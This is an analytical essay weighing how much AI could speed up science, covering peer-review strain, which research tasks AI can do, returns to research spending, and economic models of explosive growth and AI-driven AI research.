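Papers are arriving faster than people can check them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026 (*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026). At ICLR, another machine-learning conference, submissions rose 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while the number of reviewers rose only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674 (ICLR, 2026). *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* predicts more than 60,000 submissions to ICLR 2027, which would require three times as many reviewers as the year before if each did the same amount of work.

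Counts like these don't establish that AI caused the growth, as *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cautions. AI has also become a more popular subject to study. Submissions to *Organization Science* are better evidence because the journal isn't about AI. They rose 42% after ChatGPT's release, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that much of the increase came from manuscripts a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted.

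The shortage of reviewers began before most of this. In one large submission system, people accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026). An editor who wants two reviewers now has to ask about nine people instead of five. The number of invitations also more than doubled, so the number accepted probably didn't fall.

Some new authors can't help review papers. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who was qualified to review, and ICLR now limits each author to one such submission.

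In the economic model of *The Verification Bottleneck*, speeding up one step of research can slow down the whole, contrary to what Amdahl's law implies. Once AI makes papers easy enough to produce, the time people spend reviewing and the amount of verified knowledge can both fall, even if editors use their reviewers as well as possible. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has shown that any field has passed that point.

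AI already does some of the checking and could do more. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) cites estimates that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were very likely AI-generated, and that over 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 contained invented references. A program could catch an invented reference in seconds, so that part of the problem is easy to fix. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a more open approach at the AAAI conference, which gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. An AI reviewer that wrongly accepts half of the bad papers, as The AI Scientist's did, wouldn't be much use as a replacement for human reviewers.

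Waiting for a journal often delays a scientist's career more than it delays discovery. Machine-learning researchers read each other's preprints before a conference accepts them, and a battery company can work without peer review. The more serious problem is that readers have to find the good work among everything else. For example, among 3,465 papers that looked for links between selected exposures and health outcomes in a US health survey, 411 effectively repeated another paper.

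Data analysis by AI could also produce false findings in bulk. If 1,000 agents each test a different false hypothesis on the same dataset, about 50 will find a "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold. The Transmitter's *Mass-produced science is coming. What happens to scientists?* suggests borrowing a solution from machine-learning competitions. Researchers would explore a public dataset with AI, then confirm their findings on a private one the agents hadn't seen. Only two or three of the 50 false results would pass the second test by luck. This would take far less human time than asking referees to spot the rest.

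### The tasks of a medical scientist

The slow steps also set a limit within a single job. In Erdil and Barnett's list of a medical scientist's 14 tasks, abstract reasoning means language, logic and mathematics alone. Epoch AI's table also gives O\*NET's score for how important each task is to the job:

| Importance | Task | Abstract reasoning alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | No |
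| 91 | Evaluate effects of drugs, pesticides, microbes and so on | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease and treatment | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop methods and instruments, analyse data, present findings | No |
| 78 | Teach medical and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and physiological processes | No |
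| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate causes and transmission of disease | No |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry on standards | Yes |
| 60 | Advise physicians and researchers | Yes |

If every task took equally long and AI did the six "yes" tasks instantly, the scientist would work 14/8 = 1.75 times as fast. The labels are Erdil and Barnett's guesses, and some look generous to AI. For example, teaching a student to handle a pipette takes more than words. They also had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the work needs physical presence or complicated use of a computer.

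Four of the eight tasks in the "no" column are mainly hands-on: following safety procedures, evaluating the effects of substances, preparing samples and using equipment. Robots do parts of these, but only in a few laboratories. The other four (planning studies, developing methods, studying physiology and investigating disease) combine thinking and experiment, and agents such as Robin have since begun to do some of the thinking.

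If agents could also do all four of those tasks instantly, the speed-up would rise from 1.75 to 14/4 = 3.5 times. They can't yet (Robin and a person got very different results from the same data), so 3.5 is an upper limit for agents that can't do physical work. The limit is approximate because O\*NET's scores measure importance, not hours. Erdil and Barnett's main point still holds, but they considered only abstract reasoning, and agents can now do much more than that.

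### Choosing what to study

Agrawal and colleagues, three economists, expect human judgement to remain central to science. By judgement they mean the ability to recognise what matters, practically and morally, about how things are or could be. It includes taking context into account, weighing conflicting goals, and guessing at causes from little evidence.

Their model divides research into four stages and multiplies the productivity of each:

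scientific productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

The terms for questions and ideas measure how readily a team comes up with them. The term for designs is the chance that a design passes its test, and the term for tests is the number a scientist can run in a given time. Because the terms multiply, a design tool that doubles the chance of success doubles the output, however slow the tests are. The model includes this benefit of better designs, which Amdahl's law leaves out. But the chance of success can't exceed 100%, and if any term is close to zero, the output will be too.

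Agrawal and colleagues think AI helps most with design, where there is plenty of data and a clear goal. They think people are needed more for choosing questions, deciding which few combinations of ideas deserve attention, weighing a drug's effectiveness against its safety, and telling a discovery from an equipment fault. In one of their examples, Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to look for materials that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics found problems with the proposed materials, and one wished that the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". The team replied that it had been testing methods and hadn't claimed to have found the right materials. Agrawal and colleagues also cite a study of specialist laboratories that hired more biologists after AlphaFold arrived, because someone had to check and interpret its predictions.

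The paper's model assumes that people will stay ahead in judgement for about ten years, but the paper doesn't rule out that AI will catch up. Some of its evidence suggests that AI might. The paper's typical case of human judgement is the ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from two or three examples. The best AI models' scores on these puzzles rose from about 9% in early 2024 to 87.5% by the end of that year. On a harder second version, they had reached 54% by January 2026, close to the average person's 60%.

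Mathematics has moved even faster. In March, Agrawal and colleagues wrote that a mathematician still had to supply the high-level intuition to guide an AI system through a proof. By October, OpenAI's model was producing most of its hundreds of results from a single prompt to a single agent. People still chose the problems, but they chose from open questions that mathematicians had built up over decades, which takes less judgement than compiling such a list.

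Some direct evidence also suggests that models are getting better at choosing the next step. Anthropic tested this at 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude's suggestion won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the company's best model in November 2025. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points because the sample is small, so the improvement is probably real but could be small. Choosing how to investigate a crashed training run is also a much smaller decision than choosing which disease to work on, and Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals.

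People could keep making the judgement calls without slowing research much. If setting the direction takes 5% of the time and AI does the rest instantly, research could go 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own staff. But people usually need to understand the last result before they can choose the next question well, and understanding it may take far more than 5% of the time, as David Harvey found with the new multiplication algorithm.

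## Is research the most valuable use of AI?

Getting past these slow steps would matter less if AI could do more good elsewhere. The main alternative is ordinary work, such as keeping accounts, answering customers and processing insurance claims. There are a great many of these tasks, though none is as exciting as curing a disease.

According to Erdil and Barnett's article for Epoch AI, the heads of three leading AI companies emphasise research, a view the article argues against. Dario Amodei of Anthropic lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, three of which the article classes as research (in biology, neuroscience and economics). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI may, like the transistor, become useful throughout the economy, but expects its effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else".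 Critics of the article reply that these executives were mostly explaining how large AI's benefits could be, not trying to divide them between research and other work.

The OECD volume that Nolan introduces offers more economic evidence. For example, industries that rely on physics, from electrical engineering to computing, contribute more to Europe's output than retail and construction combined. This shows how much the economy depends on past research, but not how much another year of research would add.

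### How much growth comes from research?

Erdil and Barnett start with US labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that growth came from capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment. Total factor productivity added 0.8 percentage points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits 0.2 of those 0.8 points to privately funded research. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated in 2023 that public research accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth, which is another 0.2 points.

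That is 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing know-how.

Their figure for private research is too low because it omits what firms gain from their own research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that its series covers only spillovers, the benefits that reach other firms. The investing firm's own gains appear elsewhere in the statistics, and BLS says that both parts are needed for the total. A separate series, in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* data, tracks how much firms' growing stock of research adds to labour productivity. It rose from 96.8 in 1987 to 101.5 in 2024, or about 0.13 points a year. Including it brings research's contribution to 0.53 points.

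A larger correction is more debatable. A company that keeps buying the same machine gets less from each extra one, so without new technology, capital deepening would eventually stop. In the standard growth model, some of the credit for new equipment therefore belongs to whatever made it worth buying. One point of growth in total factor productivity ends up supporting about 1.67 points of growth in labour productivity (1 divided by labour's share of output, 0.6). Applying this to research gives the last row:

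| What counts as research's contribution | Points a year | Share of the 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers from private research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Plus public research | 0.4 | 21% |
| Plus gains to the firms that pay for research | 0.53 | 28% |
| Plus the investment that research makes worthwhile | About 0.9 | About 46% |

The last row is a rough estimate, and slightly too high because it counts some research spending twice. Even so, more than half of growth in that row comes from other causes. Erdil and Barnett are probably right that research doesn't produce most growth, but a fifth is near the bottom of the plausible range for its share. All four rows also depend on official statistics, which can miss the gain when discoveries get cheaper, as with the battery company's second electrolyte.

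Economy-wide productivity figures don't yet show an obvious effect from AI in either research or ordinary work. US total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). That matches the long-run average and is slower than the year before.

### More workers or more researchers?

The past may not be a guide to AI, so Erdil and Barnett also compare the effects of adding labour to research and to the wider economy. In the US, 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. They think this is probably around five times the effect of research, which implies that 10% more research would raise output by about 1.2%. An influential 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues assumes that research drives all growth in total factor productivity. Even its estimates imply that 10% more research would raise output by only about 3%, half the effect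 of labour.

But by Erdil and Barnett's figures, the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research and development. Adding 10% to the whole workforce therefore takes about 20 times as much AI work as adding 10% to the research workforce, but raises output only five times as much. For the same amount of AI work, research raises output four times as much, or ten times as much using the Bloom estimate. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of research, because the 1.2% assumes that laboratories and equipment grow along with the staff, and the benefits take years to arrive.

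The better use therefore depends on how much AI labour there is. While capable agents are scarce and expensive, society probably gains more from each one that does useful research than from one that does other work. If they become cheap and plentiful, research will run short of equipment and good questions long before the rest of the economy runs out of work for them. Erdil and Barnett mainly describe a world of plentiful AI labour, where their conclusion is hard to dispute.

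Their critics have reasons to expect research to come first. If the first AI systems that can replace a skilled worker cost a lot to run, companies will use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are very well paid. In research, a few excellent ideas also outweigh many bad ones, as long as someone can tell them apart. A system that is sometimes brilliant and often wrong could therefore be useful in a laboratory well before anyone would let it perform surgery. AI research is also less regulated than many other jobs, and AI companies understand it better than any other kind of work.

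These reasons apply best to AI research. They are a much weaker answer to Erdil and Barnett's point about the medical scientist, who also has to prepare tissue samples.

Ordinary work has bottlenecks too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews economic models in which AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, and in several of them the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back growth. If AI can process an insurer's claims but can't inspect a flooded house, a tenfold increase in AI labour won't produce ten times as much insurance. The 6% figure is a reasonable guide to the effect of adding a little labour of every kind, but it doesn't tell us much about adding a huge amount of one kind.

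### What does a dollar of research return?

Research could cause a small share of growth and still be an excellent investment, because countries spend so little on it. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the return by imagining that the US stops all research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. The country saves a year of research spending, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit per dollar is:

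(growth rate ÷ discount rate) ÷ (research spending ÷ GDP)

The discount rate is how much less a benefit counts for each year people wait for it. If income per person grows 1.8% a year and the discount rate is 5%, one year's progress is worth 36% of a year's GDP. Research costs about 2.7% of GDP, so each dollar spent on research returns $13.30.

This method includes failed projects, which case studies of successful inventions leave out. It also avoids tracing each spillover, since all of them end up in national income. But it attributes all growth in income per person to research, which Erdil and Barnett dispute. If research causes only 0.4 points of growth, the same formula gives about $3.

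| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, without delay | $13.30 |
| The benefits start after 10 years | $8.10 |
| The cost includes all the new equipment that growth needs | $4.00 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 1.1 points a year | $21.50 |
| Research causes only 0.4 points of growth | About $3 |

Jones and Summers calculated every row except the last, changing one assumption each time. They consider $5 a conservative estimate, and think that accounting for health benefits or errors in measuring inflation could easily raise it to $10 or $20. A delay would lower the $3 figure further, but the figure suggests that research can pay for itself several times over even on the sceptics' accounting.

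AI would add to existing research, so the return on extra research matters more than the average return. Jones and Summers estimate both. In their most pessimistic case, doubling research effort raises its output by only 17%, but an extra dollar still returns $3.70 because new ideas help researchers find later ones. That calculation also attributes all growth to research, and it covers only modest increases in effort, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI multiplied research effort by ten.

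### Why valuable research can be hard to sell

Most of the value of a new idea goes to people who didn't pay for it. Rivals copy it, customers get a better product for less than it is worth to them, and later researchers build on it. For example, basic research on bacteria in Yellowstone's hot springs led to the gene-copying method that the biotechnology industry depends on. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American producers had kept only about 2% of the value of technological advances since 1948.

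This makes research worth more to society than its price, but also a worse product to sell. If an AI company rented out a team of agents for $1 million, an insurer could use them to process claims and save $1.5 million in wages. A battery company could use them to find an additive worth $10 million to society, but rivals would soon copy it, so the company would earn only $800,000. The insurer would rent the agents and the battery company wouldn't, even though the additive would do nearly seven times as much good.

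Savings in ordinary work also spread, because competition eventually lowers the price of insurance. But a rival insurer has to rent its own agents to get the same saving, while a rival battery maker may only need to analyse the additive.

Drug research is an example of this problem. In an essay that Nolan summarises, Jack Scannell writes that the field badly needs better disease models, such as cells or animals that respond to a drug the way patients do. A company that builds one and uses it to find a successful treatment shows competitors that the biological mechanism works, and they can then pursue it without having paid for the model. Companies prefer to invest in new molecules, which they can patent. AI is particularly good at designing molecules, so companies may use it for a step that is already improving quickly while better disease models remain scarce.

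Companies earn good returns on some research. Jones and Summers cite a review that puts private returns at 20–30%, but firms choose projects whose benefits they can keep. Sometimes they even do too much research. A firm that makes a machine slightly more cheaply may take over the whole market and make large profits, while society gains only the small saving.

Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies will earn more from ordinary office tasks than from systems that act like Nobel laureates. This seems likely for sales to customers, and it is consistent with the tiny share of ChatGPT messages that involve advanced science. But revenue is a poor measure of how much good each use does, which is why Jones and Summers see a central role for public policy. A government or charity could pay for the battery company's agents and find that the benefits far exceed the cost, if it counts everyone's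 gains.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

How long the benefits last also matters. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention by their effect on productivity.

A better light bulb raises output once. If it makes workers 5% more productive and companies take ten years to install it, annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for those ten years. Growth then returns to its old rate, although output stays 5% higher than it would have been.

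The electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, led to further inventions as people found new uses for it. Early factories drove their machines with belts from a central engine. Electric motors wasted less energy and let owners rearrange the factory, which raised output again. Growth stays higher for longer because each new use raises output, as the light bulb did.

A microscope makes it easier to invent other things. Economists call a tool like this an invention of a method of invention. Hybrid corn is a good example because the breeding technique was a way to create many better varieties rather than just one. Zvi Griliches, who studied it in the 1950s, estimated that research on hybrid corn had returned about $7 per dollar spent.

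Nolan claims that growth from better research lasts longer than growth from automating ordinary work. If so, using AI for research should be more valuable in the long run, even if the gains start out smaller. But ordinary automation could also sustain growth. Erdil and Barnett expect a larger economy to invest more, build more AI systems and learn from using them, so growth could keep rising without much formal research. The growth from using AI in research may also fade if each new discovery is harder to make than the last.

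Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope. Their evidence that it keeps improving is strong, but when they wrote in 2025, the evidence that it makes research more productive was weaker. Early versions of their paper cited Toner-Rodgers's study of materials scientists, and after MIT disowned that study, they called for credible evidence to fill the gap. They also found that scientists' share of requests to Claude was about seven times their share of jobs, but that tasks directly related to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all requests. These figures predate most of the research agents and all of the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which considerably strengthen the case for a microscope, at least in mathematics.

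### Which disagreements are about what counts as value?

Better evidence could settle some of this dispute. How much growth comes from research is a factual question, although economists have argued about it for decades. Whether AI learns to do a medical scientist's job before an accountant's is also a factual question, and the next few years may answer it.

People who accept the same forecasts may still disagree about whose gains count. An AI company may care mostly about revenue, a government about its own citizens, and a charity about people in poor countries, who often wait decades to benefit from new medicines. Some critics of Erdil and Barnett care most about national power. They argue that research on AI, chips and weapons could matter more than ordinary automation even if it adds less to GDP, because a country that falls behind in those fields may not be able to catch up.

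People also disagree about how much the future should count. According to Jones and Summers, the British government has used a discount rate of 3.5% and the American government up to 7%. Under their simplest assumptions, a dollar of research is worth $19 at 3.5% and $9.50 at 7%. Market interest rates can inform this choice, but they can't fully determine how much a benefit to people in 2080 should matter today.

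The largest disagreement is probably about health. GDP counts what people spend on medicine, but not what a longer life is worth to them. A retired teacher who avoids dementia for ten years adds little to GDP, which may even fall if the family no longer pays for a care home. Nordhaus estimated in 2005 that Americans' gains from living longer had been worth more than the measured growth in their consumption.

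Counting these gains could raise research's share a lot. For example, if better health were worth as much as all 1.9 points of productivity growth, and research deserved credit for half of the health gains, its share of the combined total would rise from about 21% to 36%. But it is hard to determine how much credit research deserves. Clean water saved many lives because scientists had discovered that germs cause disease, but also because workers dug trenches and laid pipes. A new dementia drug would likewise need factories to make it and nurses to care for the patients who take it, and AI could help with that work too.

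## How much could the pace of technical progress rise?

The value of AI in research depends partly on how much faster technology improves when there is far more research. Economists usually model this with an idea production function, an equation that relates the growth of technology to research effort and existing technology. In its simplest form, the equation implies that capable AI could produce centuries of progress in a decade, but with bottlenecks added, it can imply very little change for 40 years.

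### The idea production function

A common version is:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and α is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time. With λ = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies growth by 1.68 rather than 2, and having 100 times as many multiplies it by about 32. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. With β = 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same number of researchers produce less than a fifth of the growth they did before.

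*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses these values for the whole economy. They come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research effort rises steeply in every industry it examined, while growth doesn't. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research effort across the whole economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

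*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes this reading of the data. It finds that American firms get more patents per unit of research than they used to, and that the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth has held fairly steady. The growth that patents don't explain has declined. If this is right, the usual estimate of β is too high, because the slowdown it attributes to research came from somewhere else, and extra research would achieve more than the equation implies. But patent counts, like paper counts, can rise without any increase in good ideas.

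#### What one doubling does

For technology (A) to improve at a constant rate, S^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research effort (S) normally grows 4% a year, so S^0.75 grows 3% a year. A^2.4 also grows 3% a year if A grows 1.25%. Technology therefore improves by 1.25% a year for as long as research effort keeps growing by 4%.

Now suppose AI makes every researcher twice as productive overnight and then never improves again. Growth jumps to 2.1%, but technology soon gets ahead of where it would have been, which makes the next ideas harder to find, and the extra growth fades:

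| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | Same |
| 10 | 1.8% | 7% higher |
| 25 | 1.5% | 14% higher |
| 50 | 1.4% | 19% higher |
| Eventually | 1.25% | 24% higher |

A 24% gain would be worth a huge amount of money, but it would happen only once, and most of it would take decades to arrive.

The equation also implies that if research effort stopped growing, growth would halve in about 33 years. AI might therefore be needed just to keep growth at its old pace. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides by one of Bloom's co-authors, treats this as a real possibility. American incomes have grown about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps those inventions kept growth from falling rather than raising it, and AI will do the same.

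### Three centuries in a decade

AI could bring more than one doubling, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the point at which AI systems can collectively do as much research thinking as all human researchers. They consider this likely within two decades and possible much sooner. After that, research effort would grow with computers and software instead of with the number of trained researchers.

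In their conservative scenario, AI gets 2.5 times as efficient each year and the computing available to run it doubles. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would raise the level of technology about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the ordinary rate. Solving the equation in continuous time gives a slightly lower answer, about 33-fold or 280 years. The same method gives the other rows here:

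| Growth of research effort | Effort after ten years | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1.5 times | 10 |
| 40% a year | 29 times | 29 |
| Doubling every year | 1,000 times | 81 |
| 2.2-fold a year | 2,700 times | 99 |
| Fivefold a year | 10 million times | 280 |
| 25-fold a year | 100 trillion times | 660 |

The last row is their aggressive scenario, in which AI also speeds up its own improvement. Diminishing returns are severe throughout the table. Increasing effort 10,000-fold, from a thousand times to ten million times, only raises the progress made in a decade from 81 years' worth to 280.

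Even if effort grew fivefold a year for only five years and then stayed flat, the decade would still contain about 140 years of progress. Sustaining fivefold growth for the full ten years would take about 1,000 times as much computing for running AI.

This result depends most on the assumption that thinking can substitute for everything else in research. The equation leaves out laboratories, patients and six-week battery tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and in a footnote they try an alternative, which they credit to Phil Trammell, where growth rises only with the logarithm of effort. In this version, a growing population of AI researchers first does the work that can be done in parallel, and eventually has to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. Before ideas get any harder to find, ten million times the effort would multiply growth by about 180,000 in the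 main equation, but by only about 13 in the alternative. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that under the alternative, one could no longer be confident of a century of progress in a decade.

A related assumption is that λ and β stay the same when effort rises ten million-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimated β from a period in which effort grew about 4% a year, and nobody has observed an increase close to ten million-fold. The assumption could make the estimated pace too high or too low. Some of what looks like duplication among human researchers may be a decline in average ability as the profession expands, which wouldn't happen with copies of an AI model.

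MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think experiments won't hold progress back too much. AI researchers could rely more on simulations and old data, and could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought making each remaining experiment as informative as possible. People whose desk work AI had taken over could move into laboratories. These are good arguments for a large speed-up in chemistry, say, but we can't tell from them whether it would be threefold or thirtyfold.

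Their other main argument is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could produce a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made none. I think this is the weakest step. The average could rise that way, but if industries depend on each other, enormous progress in a few of them may do little for the economy as a whole.

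### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model around this dependence. In the model, producing anything takes many tasks, and each is a weak link, meaning that doing more of the other tasks can't fully make up for a shortfall in it. The idea is similar to Amdahl's law, but applied to a whole economy's output rather than the time a project takes.

Suppose a battery company has ten tasks, each one person's full-time job, and every battery needs a fixed amount of the tenth task. AI learns to do the other nine instantly and for free. If only the old specialist can do the tenth task, output doesn't rise. If all ten people can do it, output rises tenfold but no further, however good AI gets at the other nine.

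Companies usually have a little more room than this. They can run more simulations and test fewer cells, for example. Economists measure that room by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At 0 there is none, and at 1 or more, an unlimited supply of some tasks could make output unlimited. Between 0 and 1, automating 90% of equally important tasks with infinite productivity multiplies output by:

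| σ | If people stay in their old jobs | If everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |

Jones and Tonetti use the middle column for their simplest examples, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lets people move, as in the last column. So automating 90% of tasks may yield no more than a tenfold gain, and perhaps much less, but it could yield much more if σ is high and workers are adaptable.

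With σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, infinitely productive software would make the US less than 1% richer, because software is only about 2% of the economy. Automating all the thinking people do at computers, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by about 18%. These figures don't account for workers changing jobs or for any new ideas the AI would produce.

#### Two futures

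Jones and Tonetti's full model does include new ideas. Better ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the economy then has more to spend on finding ideas. They fit the model to American history since 1950 and estimate that the share of tasks machines do rose from 33% that year to 81% in 2023. Yet growth didn't accelerate, which is what one would expect if the remaining 19% of tasks were limiting it.

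They then run the model forward in two versions. In one, AI continues the historical pattern, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth creeps up to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. (An infinite income means that the equations have broken down. Something the model leaves out, such as energy or land, would presumably intervene first.)

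Jones and Tonetti expect a mixture of these two extremes. The fast version already has growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run trend, so its dates are best read as years after the whole economy begins to behave like the computer industry, which hasn't happened yet.

The difference between the two futures depends on one number, which measures whether each round of ideas and automation leads to a bigger or smaller one. If the number is above 1, growth explodes. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one, which is only slightly below the threshold. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, with nothing else changed, increases the slow version's number to about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode there too.

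The historical estimates are also shaky. Nobody has a record of which tasks machines did in 1957, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list tasks and judge how automated each was in different years. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point advantage of machines falls to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti warned in an earlier draft, in January, that the numbers were likely to change. That draft had incomes 19% above trend in 2060, compared with 13% in the later version. By May, Jones's slides put growth in the fast version at 13% in 2040.

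The model has a more specific weakness when applied to AI in research. It uses a single process of automation for making goods and finding ideas, so it doesn't allow research to be automated ahead of everything else, even though AI can now prove theorems and still can't wire a house.

#### The objection about robots

Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026) thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists take bottlenecks so seriously. Bayesian Investor takes the optimists' side in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones. The blogger accepts most of Jones's model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fast version.

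The disagreement is mostly about when robots will match people at general physical work. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably do for several more decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. On this view, σ no longer matters much once the slow tasks don't need people, because factories can make robots far faster than a country can add electricians. Limits such as energy would remain.

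Bayesian Investor's argument is sound if the robots arrive by 2030, but the evidence for that date is weaker. The post extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on thinking tasks and from research on robot dexterity, and it treats the hardware as ordinary engineering. Self-driving cars, which Jones cites, suggest that the last few percent of a physical task can take 20 years to automate.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

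The tasks left to people always limit output, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of them. In the battery company example, with σ close to 0 and people free to move between jobs, output can rise at most tenfold when AI does 90% of the tasks, a hundredfold at 99%, and a thousandfold at 99.9%. If each tenfold increase in the limit takes two years, the limit more than triples every year, but if each takes 50 years, it rises by less than 5% a year.

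Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach this conclusion with a more general model that has two feedback loops. In the first, advances in one research sector help others. For example, better chips make AI software cheaper to develop, and that software helps design chips. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

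In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, where growth goes to infinity, within six years. Full automation of software research is a demanding condition, though. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them in October.

The loop through the economy also takes time, because people have to build chip factories and power stations. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run online, includes the cost of expanding them quickly and limits on energy. But it leaves out AI's effect on ordinary research, along with all productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster a field like battery chemistry would advance.

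#### AI that improves AI

The loop is shortest in AI research, since better AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains a common test of whether this loop could sustain itself, which compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the work that the same computers can do, the next doubling comes sooner, and progress accelerates. If it raises the amount of work by only 40%, the loop fades. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this test and concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown.

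The test treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing. With a fixed number of people and chips, an explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the company ends up waiting for people to do the tasks AI can't, while improving only capability spreads the same computing over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

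Tadepalli then estimates both from recent data. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year, measured by the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, while the number of researchers at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. That gives a return of 1.07, just above the 1 that an explosion requires.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI model completes in half of its attempts. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After adjusting for the share of this progress that came from bigger computers, the return on capability is 3.45, well above 1.

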